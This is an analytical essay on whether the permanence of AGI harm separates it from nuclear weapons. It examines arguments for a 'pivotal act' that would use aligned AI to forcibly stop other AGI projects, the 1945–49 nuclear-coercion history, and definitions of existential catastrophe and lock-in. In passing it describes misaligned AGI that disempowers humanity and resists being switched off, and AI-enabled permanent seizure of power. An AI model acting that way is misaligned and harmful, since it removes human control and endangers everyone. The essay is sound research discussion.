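# Bounded and irreversible harm: does permanence separate AGI from earlier dangerous technologies?

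## The argument for using aligned AI to stop others, and the charge that it proves too much

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. An AGI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject, and aligned if its makers can rely on it not to do so. Some researchers expect that a misaligned AGI much smarter than people would kill or disempower everyone, even without malice, because people use matter and energy it could use for its own goals, and they might try to switch it off.

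One proposed response to this danger is a pivotal act, a single large action taken with an aligned AI that prevents others from building an unaligned AGI. The proposal is contentious because the others would have no say in it. Andrew Critch, who opposes it, described the plan in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022) as using AGI "to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects in the world". In a companion post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguished the result from the process used to reach it. A worldwide defence against rogue AI would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but not if many states and companies built it together.

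Critics object that the reasoning behind pivotal acts would also have justified coercion over nuclear weapons, and must therefore be flawed. One reply is that misaligned AGI could cause a permanent, civilisation-ending loss, while the world could recover from the damage earlier technologies caused. Setting out each step of the original argument helps in judging this reply.

### The proliferation argument

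In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. Its opening items contain roughly the following argument.

1. Operating a misaligned AGI at a dangerous level of capability kills everyone, so nobody gets a second try.
2. Deciding not to build AGI only buys time. The chips that developers use to train AI (GPUs) are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms.
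3. Ever weaker actors therefore gain the capability. Yudkowsky's figure is that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can.
4. Building a weak and safe AI does not help, because someone less careful will later build a strong one.
5. So while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must use an aligned AGI to stop all the rest.

Yudkowsky's usual example of such an act is to "burn all GPUs". He does not recommend it, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power the task would take. He argues that a much weaker act would not be enough, because any system able to hold back every other developer on Earth would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

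Much of the argument's force comes from the way small chances accumulate. Suppose that n actors can each build a dangerous AGI, and that each has an independent chance p of a fatal failure in any year. The chance that everyone survives t years is (1 − p) to the power nt. For illustration, with five actors over ten years, this is about 8% if p is 5% and about 95% if p is 0.1%. So the spread of the capability is alarming if the chance per actor is substantial, but much less so over a decade if it is tiny. Yudkowsky thinks that a misaligned system at this level would almost certainly kill everyone, and that nobody is on course to align one.

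Yudkowsky grants an exception to the premise about delay: abstaining would lift the time limit if hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. In a March 2023 article for TIME, he asked for something close to that, an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with states willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A coalition of governments would then stop others from building AGI, with no AGI involved. The case for coercion is much the same whether governments or an aligned AGI carry it out, so the comparison with nuclear weapons has force against both versions.

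### The same argument about the atomic bomb

A reductio is the objection that an argument proves too much, because the same reasoning leads to an unacceptable conclusion in another case. Here the critic replaces "AGI" with "atomic bomb".

1. A war fought with atomic bombs could destroy civilisation, so nobody gets a second try.
2. Deciding not to build the bomb only buys time. The basic physics is public, and no country can keep all the world's uranium to itself.
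3. Ever weaker states therefore gain the bomb.
4. Keeping a few bombs for self-defence does not help, because it does not stop the next country from building its own.
5. So while only one country has the bomb, that country must use it, or threaten to use it, to stop all the rest.

Applied in 1945, this argument would have implied that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with atomic attack, and carry out the threat if necessary. Most people today would find that appalling. It also looks unnecessary in hindsight, since the Soviet Union got the bomb and the world survived.

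A reductio does not show which step of an argument is wrong. Someone who wants to keep the argument about AGI can accept the conclusion about 1945 or find a difference between the two cases. But they can't say that nobody in 1945 took the first premise seriously. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of early attempts to govern the bomb, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) found that many people, including many in government and science, saw nuclear technology as a threat to human existence.

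### What happened between 1945 and 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The bombing of Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year and that of Nagasaki about 70,000, according to the Associated Press' *Hiroshima observes 81st atomic bomb anniversary, calls for a nuclear-free world* (2026). No other country had the weapon for the next four years. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that two American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had written in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

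The United States first tried to control atomic weapons by agreement. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented an American plan for international control. He told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The Soviet Union would have to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with a ban on the weapons and the destruction of all existing ones within three months. He also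 wanted to keep the veto. In December the Baruch Plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb.

Others wanted to use force, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The military analyst George Eliot came closest to the reductio's conclusion. In a 1949 book, he called for the United States to threaten to drop atomic bombs on the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan.

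The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom the public knew as a pacifist, also advocated coercion, though scholars still disagree about what he proposed. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviewed more than a dozen of his public statements and found no call for an unconditional attack. From 1945 to 1947 Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control, and in a 1947 speech he called it "highly probable" that Moscow would give way. By May 1948 he had lost that confidence. In a private letter to Walter Marseille he endorsed the threat but added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

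Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, likewise reads the policy as a threat meant to prevent war and bring about a world government. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell called for preventive war. Russell made his defenders' case harder in 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia and he answered that it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it", as The Spectator (1996) reported. The comparison holds on either reading, because Russell was prepared to risk an atomic war to stop a rival from getting the bomb.

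Russell's reasons for his policy did not depend on the loss being permanent. In October 1947 NZPA, a New Zealand news agency, reported his warning that a war after the Soviet Union had a store of bombs would end western Europe, "except as a site for a few military outposts". In November 1948 he told an audience at Westminster School that the West would win such a war too, after frightful carnage. He was comparing a short war now with a far worse war later, which someone would still survive and win.

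The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ending the American nuclear monopoly almost four years earlier than American analysts had thought likely. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that the analysts had named mid-1953 as the most probable date and repeated that estimate on 24 August. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records, found that they repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after the test. By then an American weather plane had collected the fallout, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

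### How much the episode proves

The argument about the bomb was right about the spread of the weapon. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. But the catastrophe did not follow, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war is too short a record to show that the world was never in much danger. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of avoiding one for that long. The record is strong evidence only against yearly chances above roughly 3.6%. It also provides little evidence about how a nuclear war would have ended.

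According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States held back from a strike mostly for practical reasons, so its restraint does not show that people at the time had weighed the coercive argument and found it unsound. The public was tired of war, and the government was overconfident about its lead. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where to aim them. A strike would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe. Some officials also thought an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles, but the other obstacles might have been enough to prevent one anyway.

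A defender of pivotal acts can therefore make one reply that does not depend on permanence. The United States could not have stopped the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses, but an AGI capable of a pivotal act would, by definition, have the power to stop everyone. This reply does not address how many people the AGI would harm in doing so.

There is a second such reply, and I think it is the stronger of the two.

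A nuclear war begins when a government decides to launch, so governments can deter each other by threatening to retaliate. In Yudkowsky's argument, the developer destroys the world by accident, and threats cannot deter an accident that the developer does not expect. Zaidi and Dafoe also discuss accidents in their list of differences between AI and the bomb, which does not include the permanence of the harm. They say nuclear accidents are probably easier to manage because a bomb is not a complex adaptive system. They add that private companies lead AI development, that the barriers to entry are lower, and that outsiders would find it harder to verify who is building what.

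Some people accept coercion in the nuclear case, at least on a small scale. In notes added to the TIME article, Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent for striking a country outside a treaty. People who approve of that strike already think force can be a proper answer to proliferation, so the reductio works against them only if it uses the larger case of an ultimatum to a great power, with millions of lives at stake.

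### Gwern's parable

The writer Gwern Branwen's 2014 story *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* recounts the early history of nuclear weapons but reads as if it were about AI. A country called Nacirema develops a powerful technology and uses it too early, with horrific results. A celebrated scientist then urges the government to threaten its great rival with destruction unless it submits to inspection. The government does not do so, the rival catches up in half the expected time, and an arms race begins. Only at the end does Branwen identify the technology as nuclear fission and the scientist as the mathematician John von Neumann.

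Branwen wrote the parable for a planned essay on why limits on computation do not imply that AI will be safe. It is aimed at the hope that political leaders will respond well to a clear warning, so it does not offer a worked-out defence of pivotal acts. The comments below it address the reductio more directly. One commenter argued that leaders were right to reject von Neumann's plan, because the United States would have had to inspect every possible rival, destroy any that resisted, and keep doing so for as long as nuclear weapons could end the world, "That is to say, forever." One reply was that chokepoints such as uranium ore would make the policing easier, and that surviving a policy does not show that it was wise. On that view, the Cold War was the more dangerous choice, and the conclusion that the United States should have followed von Neumann's plan is one to accept, not a reason to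 reject the argument.

### The reply from permanence

Most people will not accept it, and for them the argument depends on the difference between the cases. Yudkowsky's TIME article contains the best-known statement of this difference. He writes that with superhuman AI, humanity does not learn from its mistake and try again, as it did with other challenges in its history, "because we are all gone". The irreversibility criterion is the claim that AGI differs from earlier technologies in that its worst harm is permanent and civilisation-ending.

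Yudkowsky was explaining why alignment is hard, not answering the nuclear comparison. His point was that engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure of alignment would leave no engineers alive to learn from it. Using that observation to defend stopping others by force requires four claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. The harm from AGI could be permanent. If survivors could rebuild after the worst case, there would be a second try, and the first premise of the proliferation argument would fail.
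2. The harm from earlier technologies could not be permanent. A single exception is enough to cause trouble. If a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also end civilisation for good, the critic can put that technology in place of AGI and run the reductio again.
3. Permanence is what makes the argument go through. Russell favoured coercion to prevent a war that he expected the West to survive, so at least one serious advocate did not think permanence necessary. And if the real difference is that deterrence cannot prevent an accident, or that an AGI would have the power that Truman lacked, then permanence may be doing little of the work.
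4. The remedy does not itself risk permanent loss. By Yudkowsky's own account, whoever carries out a pivotal act must run a system that is able to kill everyone, and he compares it to a nuclear core that melts down unless its safeguards hold. Success could be dangerous too. A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* argued that governments would rebuild any chip factories they lost, so the AI would have to be able to defeat every country's military, and its operators would probably have to become the government themselves or take over the existing ones. If nobody could later remove them, the cure would have produced a permanent harm of its own.

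## What bounded, irreversible and existential harm mean

All four claims depend on what makes a harm permanent. The irreversibility criterion describes the worst harm from AGI as both permanent and civilisation-ending. This conflates how large a harm can get with whether anyone can undo it, and the first does not always determine the second.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Small or local | A reactor accident | The loss of one species |
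| Worldwide | A deep world recession | Human extinction |

A reactor accident can empty the surrounding towns for decades, but the rest of the country carries on. A deep recession hurts far more people, but the factories and the knowledge of how to run them survive, so output can return. When a species of beetle dies out, nobody can bring it back, though few people may notice. Human extinction is the only one of these four harms that is both worldwide and irreversible.

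This sorting depends on what has to recover. A worker's death in the reactor accident is irreversible, and a recession also shortens some lives. If we judged each loss separately, nearly every harm in history would count as irreversible, and the criterion would not separate AGI from a car crash. So it must concern the recovery of civilisation, though this does not make the deaths any less bad. In this sense, a harm is recoverable if civilisation would, with high probability, return to a comparable level with comparable prospects.

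By this standard the beetle moves to the left-hand column, because civilisation has nothing to recover from. An irrecoverable harm must therefore be large, at least in its effect on the future, but even a very large harm may be recoverable. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates the second point with a graph of world population over the past century, on which the two world wars, the Holocaust and the 1918 influenza scarcely show.

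A harm is bounded if its mechanism sets a ceiling well short of the loss of humanity or its future, and unbounded if it sets no such ceiling. The harm from a reactor meltdown is bounded because a reactor holds a limited amount of fuel and one meltdown does not set off others around the world. The largest harm a technology has done so far may be much smaller than the largest it could do. On a smaller scale, a campfire in a dry forest may scorch only one tree, but nothing about the way fire spreads guarantees that it will stop there.

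A defender of the criterion can't show that earlier technologies are bounded just by citing the world's recovery from the damage they did, because boundedness depends on the mechanism that causes harm, not only on the outcomes so far. Japan rebuilt Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, but that is weak evidence that the world could recover from a war fought with thousands of nuclear bombs.

An unbounded harm also doesn't have to be infinite. Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could still live here. Losing all those lives would be a finite loss, though about a million times larger than the deaths of everyone now alive.

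Bostrom's own scheme also sorts risks along two dimensions, but divides them differently. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Scope runs from one person, through a region and the whole world, to all or almost all future generations. An existential risk is at the far end of both. Because scope includes time, a disaster that already affects the whole world can increase in scope only by lasting longer.

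### Global catastrophe, collapse, extinction and lock-in

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not civilisation recovers. Writers disagree about how large. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, gives two thresholds. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of everyone alive, which meets the first threshold but not the second. Ten million deaths would now be little more than 0.1% of humanity, so only the higher threshold, which today means over 800 million deaths, fits "a large share".

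In *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, Ord (2020) uses "collapse" narrowly to mean that people everywhere lose civilisation, at least for a time, and go back to living as they did before farming, without writing, cities or law. He observes that European civilisation survived even the Black Death, which killed between 20% and 50% of Europeans. He counts a collapse as existential only if the survivors cannot rebuild, so a new dark age, however terrible, would not qualify if people could recover from it.

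Bostrom's closest term is unrecovered collapse, in which humanity loses much of its economic and technological capability and never regains it. If survivors could have rebuilt but never did, the collapse would meet Bostrom's definition but not Ord's. Bostrom notes that one might expect people to rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse. On either definition, then, a plausible case that a war would end civilisation for good has to explain both the destruction and why people would never rebuild.

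Bostrom also describes plateauing, in which progress stops permanently far below what technology could achieve, and recurrent collapse, in which civilisation endlessly collapses and rebuilds. In both cases, people may recover their former level of civilisation but not their former prospects.

None of these definitions sets a deadline for recovery. Ord remarks that a disaster that looks like the end of the world to those living through it may look, over thousands of years, like one more dark period in human history. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the future that could follow. Someone could therefore agree that a war leading to a thousand-year dark age is recoverable in this sense and still think it is worth almost any effort to prevent.

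Even extinction needs a careful definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only early extinction would be a catastrophe. It would also not be a catastrophe if humans evolved into a different species, or if they left an uninhabitable Earth for comfortable settlements elsewhere. She therefore defines the catastrophe as "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

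Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life. A misaligned AGI that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth, so on his definition the death of every human being might not count as the extinction of humanity. His separate category of flawed realisation covers a civilisation that reaches the height of technology but wastes nearly all the good it could do. His example is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced people. Greaves adds that even a takeover by such machines need not be an existential catastrophe, if they went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Calling the worst AGI outcome existential, in this technical sense, therefore involves a judgement about the value of whatever comes after humans.

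Lock-in is a state of the world that nobody can later change. Ord uses the idea to sort existential catastrophes by whether the world is stuck without humans, without civilisation, or with a civilisation in a terrible form. The last, which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia, could begin without killing anyone and could even look like ordinary life. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his suggestion that permanently giving up further technological progress would qualify, if humanity could otherwise have achieved far more. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate a child, who suffers nothing at the time.

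Lock-in also affects when a catastrophe happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody starves. They date the existential catastrophe to the start of the regime, because most of the loss was settled by then. Counting deaths would date it to the eruption. This matters for the fourth claim, that the remedy does not itself risk permanent loss, because a pivotal act could destroy most of the future's value in this way without killing anyone.

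### Greaves's survey of definitions

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Greaves compares several more precise definitions.

The simplest definition of existential harm counts only extinction. It is easy to understand, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise people to say "extinction" whenever that is what they mean. But it leaves out permanent tyranny and permanent collapse, which might be nearly as bad.

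Another definition counts the value that an event actually destroys. One drawback is that nobody could be sure a takeover was an existential catastrophe while the regime might still fall. The definition could also make helping someone across the road an existential catastrophe, because doing so slightly changes which people exist in later generations, and that could happen to bring about a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster.

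She prefers to count the loss of expected value, which is the average value of all the ways the future could go, weighted by the probability of each. In its basic form, her definition is that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future on present evidence, and E[V | C] is its expected value if C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction, which Greaves says could reasonably be 90% or 50%. C is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value of the future by more than a fraction α of the amount that X would. The formula uses only differences in value, so it doesn't require deciding what a future worth exactly zero would be like.

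Much of the literature uses the concept of potential instead. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the futures still open to it. Greaves doubts that this is a real alternative. If potential is the value of the best future still possible, hardly anything destroys it, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in theory reassemble humanity. She also imagines a world dictatorship that people have only about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. The best futures remain possible, yet it would be strange to deny that such a takeover was an existential catastrophe. She concludes that potential amounts to expected value once it is defined to include probabilities.

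Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used a similar case to argue that "potential isn't binary". On their account, the regime's arrival is one existential catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape is a second. If people do escape, the gain in expected value offsets the earlier loss. In his book, Ord likewise allows for "some remote chance of recovery" after an existential catastrophe, and he deliberately leaves the thresholds vague.

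For the irreversibility criterion, "permanent" therefore has to mean that recovery is very unlikely, not that it is impossible. If a critic cites nuclear war, a defender of the criterion can't dismiss the example just because humanity would have some possibility of recovering.

Expected value does not measure permanence directly. In another of Greaves's cases, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as from extinction, so this qualifies as an existential catastrophe under the formula, even though civilisation recovers completely.

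Greaves considers the case unrealistic, and suggests that anyone who wants to exclude it could add a condition of permanence. One such condition would be that, for every later date, the event has destroyed a large fraction of the value that could have come after that date. Extinction meets this condition, but the sadist's world fails it for dates from 2200 onwards. In realistic cases a loss becomes this large only if it lasts, which may be why people so easily conflate a harm's size with its permanence.

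Some critics object to any definition that refers to value. *Democratising Risk* argues that such definitions tie the study of existential risk to the values of one group, and that researchers should study the dangers separately from the ethics of extinction. Greaves assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, and accepts that people who disagree would need a different benchmark. The objection has less force for nuclear war, where the main questions are whether anyone would survive and whether survivors could rebuild. Bostrom classes extinction and permanent stagnation, which includes unrecovered collapse, as descriptive categories. The objection has more force for a dictatorship or a world inherited by machines, because judging those outcomes depends on how good the resulting society is.

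There is also a mathematical objection, which Anders Sandberg notes in *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. Expected value might be infinite or undefined, and then "most of it" would mean nothing. This would require the value of the future to have no upper limit, and extremely valuable futures to be probable enough that the average never settled on a finite number. Sandberg guesses that most people would doubt the first condition. The worked example below assumes finite values.

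### A permanent loss that nobody recognises

In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and its members hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Advanced AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Given what they know, everyone else could rationally keep hoping until the end of human history.

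So people can live through a permanent loss without knowing that it is permanent. If a catastrophe counted as existential only when people recognised that recovery was hopeless, this takeover would never count. Neither would extinction, because nobody would be left to recognise it.

Greaves uses the case to correct the basic formula. If the resistance discovers the truth, the expected value of the future drops sharply, so the formula counts the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. But the takeover had already done the damage, and the resistance only learned of it.

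The error is to treat evidence of a disaster as its cause. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down would not cause one. Greaves therefore replaces ordinary conditional probability with an operation called counterfactual imaging, which takes into account what would happen as a result of an event but not what the event reveals about the past. Finding proof of lock-in would not make the regime harder to remove, so on the corrected definition only the takeover is the catastrophe.

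Whether a harm counts as existential can depend on whose probabilities are used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, and accepts that the verdict can then differ between people. For example, a resistance member who knows only that a dictatorship has taken over might reasonably think recovery likely, while a member of the regime's inner circle knows that it will not happen. People who disagree about whether a nuclear war would be existential may likewise share a definition but have different evidence about recovery.

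### How the chance of recovery changes the verdict

Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is 100, extinction would reduce it to 0, and an existential catastrophe is any event that removes more than half of that value. A large war then breaks out. The future will be worth 90 if civilisation recovers, because some of the damage lasts, and 0 if it never recovers.

If the chance of recovery is 95%, the expected value after the war is 0.95 × 90, or 85.5. The war has reduced expected value by 14.5, so it is not an existential catastrophe. If the chance of recovery is only 40%, the expected value is 0.40 × 90, or 36. The war has reduced expected value by 64 and is an existential catastrophe. The bombs and the death toll could be the same in both cases, because the classification depends on the survivors' chance of recovery.

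With these numbers, a war counts as existential if its chance of recovery is below about 56%. Wars just above and below that cutoff are almost equally bad. A 57% chance of recovery gives an expected loss of 48.7% of the future's value, and a 55% chance gives 50.5%. The choice of threshold matters far more. If an existential catastrophe had to destroy 90% of the future's value instead of 50%, the chance of recovery would have to be below about 11%, and the war with a 40% chance would no longer count. Since Greaves considers either threshold reasonable, two people could agree on every fact about a war and still disagree about whether it was existential.

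The result also depends on the assumption that a world that never recovers is worth nothing. If small farming communities survived indefinitely and their future was worth 25, the expected loss from the war with a 40% chance of recovery would be 49, just below the threshold.

A war that is not an existential catastrophe can still carry a serious existential risk. On the definition that counts value actually lost, the war with a 95% chance of recovery has a 5% chance of turning out to be an existential catastrophe. That chance accounts for 5 of the 14.5 points of expected loss. The other 9.5 come from the 95% chance that civilisation recovers to 90, a loss that may be permanent but is too small to be existential.

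People disagree about how much those 9.5 points matter. Bostrom proposes that people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under that rule, a recovery to 90 is as acceptable as peace, so only the war's 5% chance of disaster counts against it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule, saying that many other ways of improving the long-term future can rival reducing existential risk in expected value. Someone who agrees would count the full 14.5 points.

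Measured this way, the difference between AGI and nuclear war is one of degree. If a misaligned AGI were certain to cause extinction, the loss would be 100, about seven times the loss from the war with a 95% chance of recovery. But if that war were seven times as likely to happen as misaligned AGI, the two dangers would have about the same expected loss. And if the chance of recovery from the war were 40%, the loss from AGI would be only about one and a half times as large.

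## Why permanent loss might justify what recoverable loss does not

A worse harm justifies stronger measures whether or not it is permanent. To answer the comparison with the atomic bomb, permanence therefore has to provide a reason for coercing AGI developers that the risk of a terrible but recoverable war did not provide for coercing the Soviet Union. Three arguments might provide one. They concern learning from failure, the value of waiting and the size of the loss, though most of the people who developed them were not writing about coercion.

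### Learning from failure

Yudkowsky's remark that nobody would be left to learn from the first serious alignment failure is a special case of a more general argument.

1. Societies make dangerous technologies safe largely by using them, suffering accidents and correcting the faults.
2. This works only if each accident leaves people able to make the correction.
3. A terminal accident leaves nobody.
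4. So if a technology's first serious accident could be terminal, it has to be safe before anyone uses it, and others may have a reason to stop a careless developer in advance.

When an airliner crashes, investigators can find the fault and regulators can ground other aircraft of the same type. Passengers have died, but later flights are safer. The argument covers only the case where developers could not learn enough from the failures of weaker AI systems. Whether they could is a separate, factual question.

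The blogger Scott Alexander used gambling to make a similar argument in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). Alexander accepts that technology has been an excellent bet overall, and that people who blocked nuclear power or new housing to prevent harm caused a lot of it. But a gambler should not stake everything even on an excellent bet, and Alexander thinks developing a technology that could destroy the world does stake everything.

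The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, tells a gambler what fraction of their money to stake on a favourable bet that they can repeat. At even odds, someone who stakes a fraction f multiplies their money by 1 + f if they win and by 1 − f if they lose. If the chance of winning is p, their money grows fastest in the long run when f maximises

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

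The maximum is at f = 2p − 1. With a 90% chance of winning, the gambler should therefore stake 80%.

Suppose the gambler makes ten of these bets. If they stake 80% of their money each time, nine wins and one loss leave them with about 40 times their starting money. If they stake everything each time, a single loss leaves them with nothing, and the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

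Staking everything still has the higher average result, about 357 times the starting sum compared with 141, because the 35% of gamblers who win all ten bets end up with 1,024 times their money. A person who cared only about average winnings should therefore stake everything rather than follow the Kelly rule. The rule suits someone who values each doubling of their money equally. For that person, having nothing is infinitely bad, so no prize could justify any chance of it.

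Taken literally, then, the Kelly argument is too strict for a civilisation. It would rule out a technology with a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world, however many lives the technology saved. But it still supports a more modest conclusion, that a society that repeatedly takes a substantial chance of ruin will probably be ruined, and its earlier gains won't help because it risked those too. After a recoverable loss, the society still has resources to try again.

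One reader of Alexander's essay objected that refusing a technology is the real 100% bet. Suppose that asteroids, pandemics and other dangers have a 1% chance per century of ending civilisation. Suppose also that a new technology has a 5% chance of ending the world when introduced, but removes all the other dangers if it works. Over a thousand years, building it is then safer than going without it, because the risk is 5% rather than about 9.6%.

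This is a good objection to permanent refusal, but a weaker one to delay. If a century of research would cut the technology's own risk from 5% to 1%, waiting a century before building it carries a total risk of only about 2%. Another reader pointed out that AI research consists of many separate projects, so developers can start small and raise their stakes as results come in. The Kelly rule also permits this, provided that no single project puts everything at stake.

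A gambler can also leave the casino, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk when any developer can endanger everyone's future. The argument therefore gives people a reason to stop others from taking that risk as well as to refrain themselves. That includes stopping anyone from attempting a pivotal act with an AI that might be misaligned.

### The value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists worked out more exactly how irreversibility should affect a decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knew how much people would later value it. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too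 often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

The mistake is to ignore what they could learn by waiting. Economists call the value of that information quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

1. Nobody yet knows whether the technology will turn out well or badly.
2. If people build it and it turns out badly, they cannot undo the result.
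3. If they wait, they can find out before committing themselves.
4. So waiting may be better even if building now has a positive expected value.

For example, suppose a technology is worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −200 otherwise, and that waiting reduces the payoff by 10 but reveals which value is correct. Anyone who waits can then build the technology only if it is good.

| | Build now | Wait, then decide |
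|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo a bad outcome (loss of 200) | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 |
| People can undo most of it (loss of 20) | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76 | 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 |

The information costs 10. It is worth buying when nobody can undo the outcome, because it then reduces the expected loss by 40, but not when people can undo most of the outcome, because the reduction is then only 4. This is an instance of Bernanke's (1980) rule for business investment, given in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, that a firm should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

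In this example, waiting is better whenever the final loss is above 50. A permanent loss of 20 would lead to the same decision as a larger loss that people could reduce to 20. Permanence matters here because it stops people from reducing the loss, and how much it matters depends on the size of that loss. The Paris forest was also irreplaceable, but losing it to a ring road would have been too small a harm to justify a war.

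The argument also fails if people learn nothing by waiting. Suppose they learn the truth during the delay with probability q, and otherwise build without knowing it. Waiting is then worth 30 + 40q, which is more than building now only if q is above 25%. If q is zero, waiting is worth 10 less than building now.

Gans (2024) makes a related objection to delaying AI. If regulators discover harms mainly by seeing AI in use, delay also holds back that information, and faster adoption may be better. Gans also warns about legal uncertainty, citing a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. But regulators can learn from AI's use only if people survive it. Gans recognises that the case for speed is stronger when people can reverse the adoption of AI. That case is weakest for a system whose first serious failure would be terminal.

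A society can also build slowly, rather than building at once or waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that when a society can learn about the risks over time, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up later. They also found that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

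The timing of a pause also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing for a fixed period of safety research early in AI development with pausing later. An early pause protects more of the development that follows. In a later pause, researchers have stronger models to help them, and their results have less time to go out of date. But the earlier stages go unprotected, and the pause itself is riskier if the models by then are more hazardous. If research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay useful, the early pause is better. The later pause is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early results go out of date.

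*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the general result holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another.

Option value can count against coercion too, because an attack or a seizure of power is also hard to undo. The chance of learning that an attack is unnecessary is a reason to wait. Advocates of an ultimatum to the Soviet Union thought the United States had much to lose by waiting, since its nuclear monopoly would soon end. By waiting, the world learned that rival nuclear powers could go for decades without using their bombs. No one could have learned this if the United States had attacked in 1948.

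### Parfit's comparison

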